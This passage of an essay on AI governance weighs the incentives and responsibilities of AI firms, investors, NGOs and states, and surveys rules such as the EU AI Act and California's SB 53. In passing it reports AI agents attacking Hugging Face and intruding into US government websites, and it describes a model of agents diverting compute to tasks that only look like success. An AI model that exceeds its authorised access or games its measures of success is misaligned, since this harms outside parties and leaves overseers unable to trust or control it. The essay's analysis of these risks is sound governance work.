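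### AI firms: survival, liability and mission

An AI firm's survival can mean that it stays in business or that its people stay alive. Caution may protect the staff and owners from a disaster, but it may also let a rival take the firm's customers and investors. The commercial danger is usually nearer and easier to see. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* showed that the risk of a disaster that would hit every developer alike does little to restrain any of them.

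Liability gives a firm a financial reason to care about harm to outsiders. Görgen reports that a legal advocacy organisation has sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But a firm cannot pay out more than it has. One worth $500bn could cover at most a tenth of $5tn in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to deter the greatest harms. Some harm is also too diffuse to trace to a single firm. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* gives the example of a gradual loss of trust in online sources.

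A firm's mission can also give it a moral reason to care about the long term. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and people who joined for that reason may resist a release that endangers that goal. Outsiders can't easily tell how much weight a firm gives such a commitment against profit. Görgen notes that Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public devotes about 80 of its 261 pages to risk factors, including existential risks to humanity. Such warnings also protect a company from investors who might later sue, so they are weak evidence of moral concern. A sincere mission does not always favour caution either, because a firm that thinks it is more careful than its rivals will see staying ahead of them as part of the mission.

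### NGOs: a mandate without a direct share

NGOs' stake in the long-term future of AI comes mainly from their mandates, the purposes that founders, members or donors gave them, rather than from AI shares or tax revenue. Mandates differ, so a patients' charity might want AI to speed up the search for cures, while a group that campaigns against extinction risk might want developers to slow down.

An NGO has no direct financial stake in AI, so its warnings are harder to dismiss as self-serving. The organisation also loses little if a warning delays something useful, although its staff and the people it serves may lose as much as anyone. But NGOs still have reputations and budgets to protect. According to Görgen, Transluce, an independent lab, found the intrusions into US government websites that OpenAI had missed. A discovery like that brings an evaluator attention, while a clean result rarely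 makes the news, so evaluators have an incentive to search hard but also to exaggerate what they find.

### Investors who own part of everything

An investor with shares in only one AI firm has much the same financial stake as the firm. A universal owner has such broad holdings that its returns depend more on the whole economy than on any one firm. In *Controlling Externalities*, Dharmapala and Khanna (2023) summarise an increasingly influential theory that index funds, which buy shares across a whole market, have an incentive to reduce the harm that firms do to each other, because that harm lowers the value of their portfolios. *Universal Owners, Shareholder Primacy, and Stakeholderism* points out that maximising a portfolio's value therefore does not always mean maximising the value of each firm in it.

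A hypothetical AI firm worth $500bn could release a model early. This would add $10bn to the firm's value but would also add a 1% chance of a $5tn loss across the economy, which would wipe out the firm as well.

| Investor's holdings | Gain | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the firm only | $100m | $50m | about +$50m |
| 1% of everything | $100m | $500m | about −$400m |
| 1% of the firm and 0.1% of everything else | $100m | $95m | about +$5m |

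The investor who holds only the firm can lose no more than its $5bn stake, so a 1% chance of disaster means an expected loss of $50m. The universal owner, who holds 1% of everything, would lose $50bn, so the same chance means an expected loss of $500m. On these figures, the single-firm investor should favour release as long as the chance of disaster is below about 2%, and the universal owner only if it is below 0.2%. Between these limits they disagree, even when they share the same forecast and care only about money.

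*Externalities and the Common Owner* (Condon, 2021) makes a similar calculation about climate change. Condon supposes that the asset manager BlackRock forces Chevron and Exxon to cut their emissions by 40%, causing their share prices to fall by 20%. BlackRock's holdings in the two companies would lose $6.3bn, but a standard climate model suggests that its whole portfolio would avoid $9.7bn of damage. Condon calls this an oversimplification, and the AI version is even less reliable because nobody has a comparable model of the damage that an AI release might do.

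Real funds also own much less than the whole economy. An index fund with 1% of every listed company has no claim on wages, public services or most small businesses, all of which an economy-wide disaster would harm. And AI makes up a larger share of the stock market than of the economy. Universal Asset Owners' *What a Universal Owner Actually Owns When It Owns AI* (2026), a report from a trade publication, estimates that seven large companies heavily exposed to AI make up about 35% of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, up from around 12% a decade ago. In the last row of the table, an exaggerated version of this tilt towards AI is enough to make the early release profitable. Bostrom and colleagues add that investors often cannot buy into secretive start-ups or private companies, and might not rebalance in time if AI changed the economy quickly.

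Investors with holdings across the economy may still not limit AI risk if each is too small to affect it. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents divert some of their computing capacity from useful work to tasks that only look like success. More diversion raises the probability of a loss that hits the whole economy. Each investor accounts for what it would lose, but takes the probability as given because its own investment barely changes it. When all investors reason this way, they can build more AI capacity than is good for them collectively, and a small coordinated cut would leave people better off. Pinter also constructs an example with two industries in which the market builds too little AI in one of them, because expanding AI there would reduce diversion across the whole economy. The model therefore shows why investors can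 fear a disaster and still fund the AI that makes it more likely, though it does not show that they always build too much.

Some people may buy AI shares because they fear AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper that AI agents wrote to Chen's specification, models a sudden leap in AI that makes the economy much richer but cuts an ordinary household's consumption by a quarter. AI shares gain value in that event, so they partly insure households against it. If the event has a 1% chance of happening in each period, the price-dividend ratio of AI shares is roughly double that of other shares. Households that buy AI shares as insurance have a stake in the success of the firms that threaten their wages.

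*Do Universal Owners Vote to Curb Negative Corporate Externalities?* (2019) also casts doubt on the theory. It found that from 2013 to 2016, universal owners in the United States supported resolutions on such harms less than similar funds did. And a universal owner has a financial interest only in preventing harm that reaches its assets. The girl in Azerbaijan owns no shares and buys little from companies that issue them, so her death would leave the portfolio almost unchanged.

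### Short terms and distant losses

Many decision-makers will leave their posts before the results of their decisions are known. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a warning that policymakers may not plan far beyond the current administration. A minister who funds safety research takes the political damage now, and a successor may get the credit.

Short planning horizons matter less if the danger is close. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgements of 272 experts on 24 risks. Even assuming that companies and governments adopt cost-effective precautions, the experts gave five of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. That is about the length of a parliamentary term and shorter than the life of most venture funds. The estimates are rough and agree with those from forecasting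 platforms only to within a factor of ten. But anyone who takes them seriously has reason for caution, even if they plan only as far as the next election or two.

Discounting, which counts future gains and losses for less than present ones, also weakens the long-term case less than one might expect. Condon's climate example uses a 7% annual discount rate, which reduces a loss 50 years away to about 3% of its size. At that rate, the holder of 1% of everything in the invented case would come out ahead only if the $5tn loss were at least about 24 years away. If the loss came within a decade, the holder would still be worse off.

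A fund manager's time horizon can change this calculation. Suppose that the 1% chance of disaster is spread evenly over ten years, and that the manager's bonus depends on the first year. Only a tenth of the risk falls in that year, so the manager of the universal portfolio sees an expected loss of $50m against a gain of $100m, and favours the release. Share prices could correct this, because buyers should pay less for shares that still carry nine years of risk, but only if those buyers notice the risk and believe in it.

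Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, find that in their model, the higher the risk of extinction, the less people gain from cutting it by one percentage point. People discount the future partly because they might not live to see it. Those who care about their descendants can partly offset the risk of their own death by having children, but this doesn't protect against extinction. A family that stays the same size therefore discounts the future at the yearly risk of extinction. If that risk is M, the family's expected future is worth 1/M years of present well-being. Cutting the risk from 2% to 1% raises this from 50 years to 100, while cutting it from 10% to 9% raises it only from 10 to about 11.

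The paradox depends on the danger recurring every year. If AI instead brings a single dangerous transition, followed by an ordinary 1% yearly risk, a 10% chance of extinction during the transition reduces the 100 expected years by about 10, while a 1% chance reduces them by only one. The greater danger then gives people more reason to act. Much therefore depends on whether superintelligence would remain dangerous after it arrives or only during the transition.

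Even quite impatient people could have strong reasons to pay for safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an imaginary planner who maximises everyone's welfare and discounts the future at 3% a year. The planner would give up at least 10% of all consumption every year to avoid a risk of doom of about 1%, which is in line with LeCun's low estimates. The baseline assumes that safe AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, which makes the future at stake unusually valuable. Someone who expected slower growth might pay less.

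Bostrom and colleagues suggest that superintelligence could also make people more patient. Someone who expects it to lead to medicine that greatly extends life has a selfish reason to care about the distant future, because they might live to see it. More durable agreements would help as well, since an actor has little reason to plan for the next century if others can undo the plan within a decade.

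### If nobody survives

The financial case for caution weakens when the risk is human extinction, because nobody would be left to own a portfolio or miss the returns. In Chen's model, a higher chance of extinction likewise makes AI shares less attractive as insurance, since they pay only if somebody survives to collect. Extinction also wouldn't make a fund manager look worse than competitors, whose funds would disappear too. Share prices and fund rankings are therefore poor guides to this risk.

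People still have a stake in staying alive, whatever they own. The American judge Richard Posner estimated the cost of human extinction in dollars. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he inferred a value of $50,000 per life from what people pay to avoid small risks of death, which gives about $300tn for everyone then alive, and doubled that total to allow for future lives. The paper criticises his analysis as fragile, and the exact figure is not reliable. But even if the true cost were a hundredth of his $600tn, a 1% chance of extinction would carry an expected cost of $60bn, six times what the firm in the invented case would gain from its early release.

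A pension fund's members would care about losing their lives, but the fund's rules may cover only returns. Its trustees can cite harm to the portfolio when they oppose the release of an AI system that might leave the members alive but poorer. To oppose a release that might kill the members, the trustees would have to treat the members' lives, as well as their pensions, as part of what the fund exists to protect.

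## What each actor is responsible for

Pension fund trustees who see protecting their members' lives as part of the fund's job accept a responsibility as well as a stake. An actor can rightly be blamed for failing to meet a responsibility even if it had nothing to gain by meeting it. Most people would agree that an AI firm has some responsibility for what its models do. There is less agreement about a fund that owns 1% of the firm, a government on another continent or a charity that tested the model.

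### Cause, capacity, profit and role

An actor may be responsible for a risk because it caused the risk, could reduce it, profits from it, or holds a role that carries duties. *Global Justice*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses contribution, capacity and benefit as guides to who should remedy a global problem. A role is a separate basis for responsibility. A teacher, for example, has duties to her pupils even if she did nothing to cause their difficulties.

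In the earlier example of a model that could help someone start an epidemic, the AI firm causes the risk by releasing the model. The cloud provider could reduce the risk by refusing to run the model, and the shareholders profit from the model. A public health agency has the job of protecting people from epidemics, even though it didn't build the model and earns nothing from it.

Each ground has a weakness, as the encyclopedia's discussion of climate change helps show. Critics of the rule that polluters should pay object that few people knew before 1990 that greenhouse gases could change the climate. Leading AI firms can't claim the same ignorance. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) working on the risks of AI as early as 2016, before Anthropic existed. A problem with the rule that beneficiaries should pay is that people often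 can't control whether they benefit. A nurse whose employer enrols her in a pension scheme may own AI shares without knowing it. Under a rule based only on ability to pay, a rich bystander could owe more than a culprit with no money. Duties that come from a role cover only what the role's designer foresaw.

AI firms are responsible for the risks of AI because they help create them, have the capacity to reduce them and profit from the technology. Only one or two of these reasons may apply to states, investors and NGOs, so an account of responsibility has to explain how to combine them.

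### Young's social connection model

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed such an account in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), using the clothing industry as an example. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which dealt with an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, which used many small factories, and some of these sent work out to people's homes. Workers at the bottom of such chains often faced long hours, unsafe buildings and pay below the legal minimum. The factory owners said they had little choice, because competitors would undercut them if they paid more.

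Under what Young calls the liability model, people are to blame for a harm if their voluntary and informed actions caused it. Young keeps this model for managers who break labour law and officials who fail to enforce it. But it leaves out the retailers and shoppers whose ordinary purchases keep the system going. Under Young's social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it, even if nobody can trace a particular injury to a particular purchase. This responsibility is mainly forward-looking, and people can meet it only by acting together. Normal business practice is also open to question under this model, whereas the liability model is concerned with departures from it.

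Sharing responsibility doesn't mean sharing it equally. Young's later work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, offers four considerations for deciding what to take on:

- **Power:** how far an actor can change the system. The head of a leading AI firm has far more power than one of its customers.
- **Privilege:** how easily an actor could bear the cost of change. A wealthy shareholder can accept lower returns more easily than a temporary worker can accept losing a job.
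- **Interest:** how much an actor would gain from change. Victims therefore have responsibilities too, such as speaking out, unless this would demand an extraordinary sacrifice.
- **Collective ability:** whether an actor already belongs to a group that can act together, such as a union or an association of shareholders.

An AI firm that cuts safety testing because its rivals would otherwise overtake it makes the same excuse as the factory owner in the clothing industry. Young notes that the usual answer to such pressure is a minimum standard enforced by the state, which protects decent employers from being undercut by less scrupulous ones.

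The resemblance is incomplete, however. Structural injustice, as Young defines it, threatens large groups with domination or deprivation while giving others power or abundance, whereas human extinction would kill the winners too. Responsibility is also easier to trace in AI than in the clothing industry, Young's main example. The retailer Nordstrom had over 50,000 contractors and subcontractors, but only a handful of firms train the most capable AI models. Investigators can often find out what each of these firms did, so blame has a larger place in AI.

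*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that Young's social connection model plays down culpability, for example that of American voters who re-elected George W. Bush and so allowed the Iraq war to continue. An AI firm that hid a failed safety test might likewise describe itself as one participant in a flawed system. Young would not have to accept this, because her model is meant to supplement the liability model. The firm would be to blame for hiding the test, and would also share the work of changing the conditions that tempted it to do so.

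### The UN Guiding Principles

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) divide responsibility between states and businesses. States have a duty to protect people in their territory or jurisdiction from abuses by others, including companies. A state may breach this duty if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse, but it is not automatically responsible for what a company does. Businesses have a responsibility to respect human rights, even where the state is weak or unwilling to act. This responsibility goes beyond obeying national law. The Principles create no new obligations in international law.

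What a business should do depends on how it is involved in a harm. Ruggie (2016), in a letter by the political scientist John Ruggie, after whom people often name the Principles, distinguishes three cases:

- A business that causes harm should stop or prevent it.
- A business that contributes to harm should end its contribution and use its leverage to reduce what remains.
- A business that has not contributed may still have a direct link to the harm through its operations, products, services or business relationships. It should use any leverage it has, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

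The Guiding Principles also require "human rights due diligence", a continuing process in which a business looks for possible harm to other people, acts on what it finds, checks the results and reports them. Looking only for risks to the company is not enough. Severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. An engineered epidemic would be severe on all three counts. But the Principles set no probability below which a firm may ignore a severe harm, and much of the dispute about AI is over how likely such harms are.

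In 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published voluntary guidance on due diligence for firms that develop or use AI. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of NGOs, criticises the final text for failing to identify many of the risks that AI poses to people and the environment. A firm could follow every step of such guidance and still miss a risk that the guidance leaves out.

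### One release and four actors

Suppose the firm in the epidemic example is about to release its model. An NGO has confirmed the worrying test results under a confidentiality agreement. A pension fund owns 1% of the firm, and the government of the firm's home country has subsidised its data centres.

| Actor | Young's social connection model | UN Guiding Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Home state | Use its power to change the rules for all firms, including for the sake of people abroad | Protect people in its jurisdiction, and take extra steps because it supports the firm |
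| AI firm | Accept blame for its own wrongs and help to end the race that rewards haste | Prevent the harm, whatever its rivals or the law allow |
| Pension fund | Organise with other shareholders | Use its leverage, seek more, and consider selling if it fails |
| NGO | Use its knowledge and contacts to help others act | No clear duty unless it operates as a business |

Both accounts assign the firm substantial responsibilities, but they differ on how much borders matter. Under the Guiding Principles, international human rights law generally neither requires a state to regulate what its companies do abroad nor forbids it from doing so. The farmer on another continent therefore has a weaker claim on the firm's home state than a citizen of that state has. Young bases obligations of justice on social and economic connections, so borders matter much less. Her account fits AI better on this point,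 because a pathogen or an AI agent can cross a border before the farmer's own government knows it exists.

The Guiding Principles and Young's model also differ on the farmer's role. Under the Guiding Principles she has rights, and the firm should consult people like her or, if that is impossible, independent experts who understand their concerns. Under Young's model she may share responsibility for change. That seems harsh for someone who has never heard of the firm, and she has too little power and information to do much, if anything. Such responsibility is more reasonable for an organised group, such as a farmers' union that already has lawyers and access to ministers.

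The pension fund is still responsible even if it owns only 1% of the company. *Human rights principles clearly apply to minority investors* (Brooksbank, 2015) reports Ruggie's view that the Guiding Principles clearly apply to institutional investors. The UN human rights office has since confirmed that shares held on a client's behalf also create a link to the company, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN Human Rights Office confirms banks have human rights responsibilities*. A fund manager therefore can't pass the whole responsibility to its clients.

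An investor that has no leverage and cannot get any can satisfy the Guiding Principles by selling its stake, though it should first consider whether leaving would cause harm. Under Young's model, however, selling to a less concerned buyer does not change the race and may not fulfil the investor's responsibility. If the fund sells, it would at least help to change the system by explaining its reasons publicly and urging other investors to act.

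The NGO's responsibility is the hardest to determine. An evaluator that stays silent may lend the firm credibility, so it has a reason to act under Young's model. But it also has a duty to keep its promise of confidentiality, without which the firm might not have let it test the AI model. It could press the firm to delay, and could refuse future agreements that would bar it from warning the authorities about a grave danger. Whether it should break its present agreement depends on how likely and how close the epidemic is, which neither account settles.

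### Assigning roles in advance

A different approach gives each kind of organisation a task before anything goes wrong. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, proposes that governments have the primary responsibility for leading and regulating. They should write standards, test and certify high-risk systems, and monitor them throughout their use. Firms that develop AI should build safety into the design, while firms that apply it should assess the risks of each use. Research institutions should provide independent tests and forecasts. Civil society and the public should express their values and scrutinise the other actors.

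This division is more specific than Young's shared responsibility, and it distinguishes developers from users more clearly than the Guiding Principles do. The proposal also says that countries' responsibilities should vary with their development and technical capacity. It discusses how to raise private money for computing centres in developing countries, but it does not include investors among the responsible parties, even though they decide which AI firms can afford to grow. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Investors, environmental, social and governance approaches and human rights* (2024) includes sovereign, pension and venture capital funds among the investors that should respect human rights.

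Dividing responsibility by role also leaves gaps when an actor fails to perform its role. In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues found that 126 of 135 governments had made some commitment to responsible AI, but only 55% of active frameworks showed evidence of implementation and only 28 countries had independent oversight bodies. The index covers many present-day harms and does not measure readiness for superintelligence, but there is little reason to think governments do better on that harder problem. Under the Guiding Principles, a firm remains responsible even where the state fails. If firms were responsible only for complying with state regulation, nobody would be responsible for a danger that no regulation covers.

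Some governments have a partial excuse. Young notes that poor states may tolerate bad working conditions because they compete for investment and can't afford inspectors. In a foreword to the index, Vilas Dhar similarly argues that poorer countries have weak rules because they depend on AI they cannot yet replace, and so lack bargaining power. A rich state that hosts the leading firms has much less of an excuse.

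### "If we do not build it, someone less careful will"

AI firms that warn of catastrophe have to explain why they build the technology. A common answer is that someone less careful would otherwise build it. This answer defends a particular firm only if four premises hold: others would build the technology anyway, the careful firm makes the outcome safer, its entry does not speed up the race enough to cancel that benefit, and the good effects excuse the risk the firm imposes.

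A firm's withdrawal could delay superintelligence even if others would eventually build it, which is plausible because several firms and at least two major powers are pursuing very advanced AI. If the delay were a year, researchers would have that year to improve safety, which the argument that "it will happen anyway" leaves out. Each firm that continues also helps make it true for the other firms that someone else would build it. Ten firms might each be right that their own withdrawal would change little, although the withdrawal of all ten would change a great deal.

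Amodei applies a similar argument to countries. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) warns that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. This gives a democratic state a reason not to stop alone, but a much weaker reason to reject a verifiable agreement that also binds its rivals.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that a careful firm such as Anthropic can lower the risk from the whole industry. Other firms can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and its public analyses of risk can improve oversight. It can also attract talented staff by being responsible, which gives its rivals a reason to match it. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that when several people name the same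 practice, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He calls this process a "Race to the Top".

This mechanism is plausible, and *Structural Responsibility* supports the general idea by arguing that people inside an unjust structure can transform it. But the evidence about recruitment comes from the head of the firm that benefits from the argument, and nobody can observe how rivals would have behaved without Anthropic. Rivals may also copy the practices that attract engineers and ignore expensive ones that outsiders can't see. Careful firms have accidents too, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has had incidents like the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, though less severe.

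**Its entry does not speed up the race too much.** Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension", because a leading firm can do more to pull others towards better practice but also accelerates the field by being ahead. He says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall.

A hypothetical case shows how much the risk depends on how far the careful firm's entry speeds up competition. Suppose that without the firm, superintelligence would bring a 12% risk of catastrophe. If the firm enters, it has a 30% chance of building superintelligence first, and its system would be half as risky as a rival's. Each year of safety research lost to faster competition adds two percentage points to the risk from a rival's system. The table gives the total risk, with and without the assumption that the careful firm's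 example makes rivals' systems a tenth safer.

| Safety research lost | No influence on rivals | Rivals' systems a tenth safer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| One year | 11.9% | 10.9% |
| Two years | 13.6% | 12.5% |

If the firm speeds up its rivals by one year, it barely helps unless it also makes them more careful. If it speeds them up by two years, it makes the world more dangerous, even though it is twice as careful and has a good influence on them. Nobody knows the real figures, but a firm that uses this defence should estimate how much it speeds up its rivals, as well as how safe its own models are.

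Another reply is that several firms can make the same argument. OpenAI started with a mission to benefit humanity, and former OpenAI staff later founded Anthropic. Each new firm may be more careful than the last, but it also adds a competitor for chips, researchers and investment. If a group now left Anthropic to build AI more carefully still, Anthropic would have reason to ask whether the new firm would replace a reckless rival or merely add to the race.

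Under the Guiding Principles, a company's good works do not offset a failure to respect human rights in its operations. If Anthropic's models cured a disease in one country, that would not entitle it to endanger people in another. Amodei defends Anthropic on different grounds, arguing that it reduces the same danger it contributes to. If that is true, the farmer may be safer with the firm than without it.

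A careful AI firm may decide to build a dangerous system because a reckless firm would otherwise build it. The public has reason to welcome that decision, but the careful firm still owes people safe development, a warning about the risks and support for rules that would stop any firm from exposing them to such systems. If the reckless firm builds its own system anyway, the public faces the risks of both.

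The same conditions apply to an AI firm. In the invented example with one lost year and safer rivals, total risk falls from 12% to 10.9%, but the firm's own system accounts for 2.1 percentage points of the remaining risk. The firm is responsible for those 2.1 points and should reduce them, even if the world would be worse without the firm. Its excuse also holds only while the other premises are true. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That commitment would be more useful to outsiders if they knew what evidence would lead the firm to stop and who would judge that evidence.

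A firm that justifies building AI on the grounds that less careful firms would build it anyway cannot use that argument to oppose rules for everyone. A rule that restrained the less careful firms would remove the main reason for competing with them, so a firm that lobbied against it would undermine its own justification. Amodei now supports legislation to slow the field, which fits this reasoning, though he still rejects a halt to development as infeasible and undesirable.

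### Many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, each can say with some truth that someone else had more to do with it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. An AI disaster might involve the researchers who trained a model, the manager who approved it, the cloud provider that ran it, the customer who gave it a bad instruction and the regulator that never examined it.

AI firms can together create too much risk even when each one follows the rules. Suppose that ten firms each release one model a year, and each release has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. A regulator that allows a risk of up to one in 500 per release would approve them all. Yet the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1% a year and about 9.5% over ten years. No single firm can bring the total risk down to a safe level. Someone therefore needs to be responsible for the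 total, and a state or a group of states is better placed to take that responsibility than any one firm.

Young's idea of shared responsibility fits this part of the problem because the firms can reduce the total only by acting together. Amodei makes a similar claim about the attack on Hugging Face, arguing that every leading AI company should act as if the incident had happened to it. Other firms therefore have a reason to check their own agents, but they are not equally responsible for repairing the damage, which remains OpenAI's job.

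The Guiding Principles require a business to give responsibility for harmful effects to people at the right level, and to support them with a budget and oversight. An AI firm could name an executive who must approve each release and can stop it, which would prevent everyone from assuming that somebody else was checking. The executive would not be the only person at fault if something went wrong, since an engineer who falsified a test would still be to blame.

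AI agents add another difficulty because they may do things that nobody ordered or foresaw. Under an ordinary fault standard, the firm running an agent might argue that it neither intended the act nor could have known about it. Young mentions strict liability, under which a party is liable for some harms that it did not intend and could not control. Applying strict liability to AI agents would give the firm a reason to watch them closely.

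### Directors, trustees and the law

The law usually leaves directors room for caution, although they sometimes say that their duty to shareholders forbids them to put safety before profit. The Guiding Principles acknowledge that company and securities law is unclear about what firms may do for human rights, let alone what they must do. But courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, generally defer to directors who make an informed decision in good faith and without a conflict of interest. A board that delayed a model because a disaster could ruin the company would be well protected. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to promote the company's success for its members, and to consider long-term consequences and effects on the community as they do so.

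A precaution is harder to justify legally when it would protect outsiders but never repay the company. Suppose a delay would cost the firm $10bn and spare the rest of the economy a larger expected loss. A universal owner might welcome the delay, but in 2024 a Delaware court dismissed a claim that Meta's directors had to protect shareholders' wider portfolios, because Delaware directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of the company those directors serve.

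Some AI firms have chosen a legal form that gives their boards more freedom to accept lower profits for the sake of safety. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires directors of such companies to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people whom the company materially affects. But outsiders have little power to insist on this balance, because only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue to enforce it.

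Trustees of pension funds usually have less freedom. American law requires those who run private-sector pension plans to act solely to provide benefits to members, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that "benefits" means financial benefits. Trustees who gave up returns purely to save lives would therefore take a legal risk, although they might argue that preventing extinction serves members' financial interests, because members must be alive to collect their pensions.

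A firm's responsibility under the Guiding Principles goes beyond what national law requires, so a gap in the law does not excuse a director who could lawfully have acted and chose not to. But states should make sure that company law does not prevent firms from respecting human rights. If company law did forbid a board to delay releasing a model that might start an epidemic, the legislature would share responsibility for the release until it changed the law.

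## What states can do: law, spending, export controls and treaties

A legislature can change company law and bind firms that disagree with it, a power that investors and NGOs lack. A state's leverage comes mainly from this lawful coercion. The rest comes from buying AI, funding it and negotiating about it with other states.

Laws, spending, export controls and treaties affect AI firms in different ways. A state can enforce a law with fines, lawsuits and ultimately the police. It can also set conditions in its purchasing contracts. A health ministry, for example, can refuse to buy any model that has not passed certain tests. Public money can pay for safety research that no firm would fund, or for a firm's data centres on condition that the firm accepts inspections. Export controls apply to suppliers, such as chip makers that need a licence to ship advanced processors to certain countries.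 A treaty binds only the states that join it, and they usually have to write its terms into domestic law before firms must obey them.

A state's power over AI also depends on which companies are in its territory. The United States hosts most of the leading AI firms as well as Nvidia, so its officials can search offices, question executives and stop shipments. China hosts their main competitors. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced processors, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, so either could disrupt the whole industry. Most other states can do little more than set conditions for selling in their markets.

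Suppose an AI firm has revenue of $100bn a year, including $20bn from the EU and $1bn from a smaller country. Suppose also that releasing a model early would be worth $10bn to the firm, as in the earlier example. The EU can outweigh that gain by threatening to close its market, but the smaller country can do so only if at least ten others of its size join it. Carrying out the threat would also harm the EU or the smaller country, because its own hospitals and businesses would lose the model. Closing a market also wouldn't keep out an engineered epidemic that the model had helped to cause.

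### Binding rules and where they begin

Several governments had rules, pledges or proposals for the most capable models by the end of 2026, with very different legal force.

| Instrument | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI | In effect since 15 August 2023 | Binding on services for the public in China |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | In effect since 2 August 2025, with EU enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Binding on models in the EU market |
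| California's SB 53 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Binding, with civil penalties |
| US executive order on pre-release review | 2 June 2026 | Voluntary for firms |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary |
| California report on shutdown powers | 18 November 2026 | Recommendations |
| Revised FRONTIER Act and SAFE AI Act | Outlined 19 November 2026 | Proposals in Congress |

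The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Their developers must document them, inform the businesses that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a firm to withdraw it. It can also fine the firm up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for the firm in the example would be $3bn, which is less than it would earn from the early release, so the Commission's power to order a withdrawal is the stronger deterrent.

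Measures China adopted in 2023 require firms to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content. These rules give officials close control over what a chatbot may tell its users, but the 2023 measures exempt research and development that a firm does not offer to the public. A government framework from 2025 discusses people losing control of AI, but only as guidance.

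The EU's duties also depend largely on a firm putting a model on the market, so a model that a firm in San Francisco used only for its own research might escape most of them. This gap is serious because a firm might well use its most dangerous system internally, to build the next one, before selling it to anyone. The Act separately excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

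California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models (California Legislature). They must normally report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). The law also protects employees who disclose serious dangers and allows the state's attorney general to sue firms that break it (Governor of California, 2025).

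California can do this because so much of the industry is there. Fortune (2025) counted 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in the state. The Governor of California (2026) reports that other states have since modelled laws on SB 53. However, the maximum penalty is $1m per violation, and the early release in the example would earn 10,000 times that. SB 53 therefore relies mostly on firms' concern for their reputation and on staff who are willing to speak up.

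State laws in America also face a federal challenge. In December 2025 Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to contest them in court, arguing that excessive state regulation was stifling the industry, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so to remove SB 53 the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to override it.

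### Export controls and the time they buy

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so they can bind a manufacturer in Taiwan.

Policy has shifted repeatedly since then. The Biden administration published a worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned it in May. That December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. *Verifying The Stack*, a July 2026 paper by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, calls the period a "regulatory interregnum" and treats advancing faster than competitors and denying them capability as complementary aims.

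Neither of those aims is safety. If export controls put a Chinese developer a year behind an American one instead of six months, the American firm could spend up to a year on safety tests without losing its lead. But it could also spend that year extending its lead, and export licences don't require it to do otherwise. The controls also give China a reason to build its own chips, which would weaken the controls over time. A government that takes a share of chip sales also has a financial motive to approve more sales.

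Chips could be more useful to governments that agreed to slow AI development together. They are physical objects made in a few factories, and training the largest models takes huge numbers of them in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could count chips far more easily than they could check researchers' ideas or algorithms. The United States would still lose part of its lead under such an agreement, and inspections could expose commercial secrets.

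### Buying power and the dispute with Anthropic

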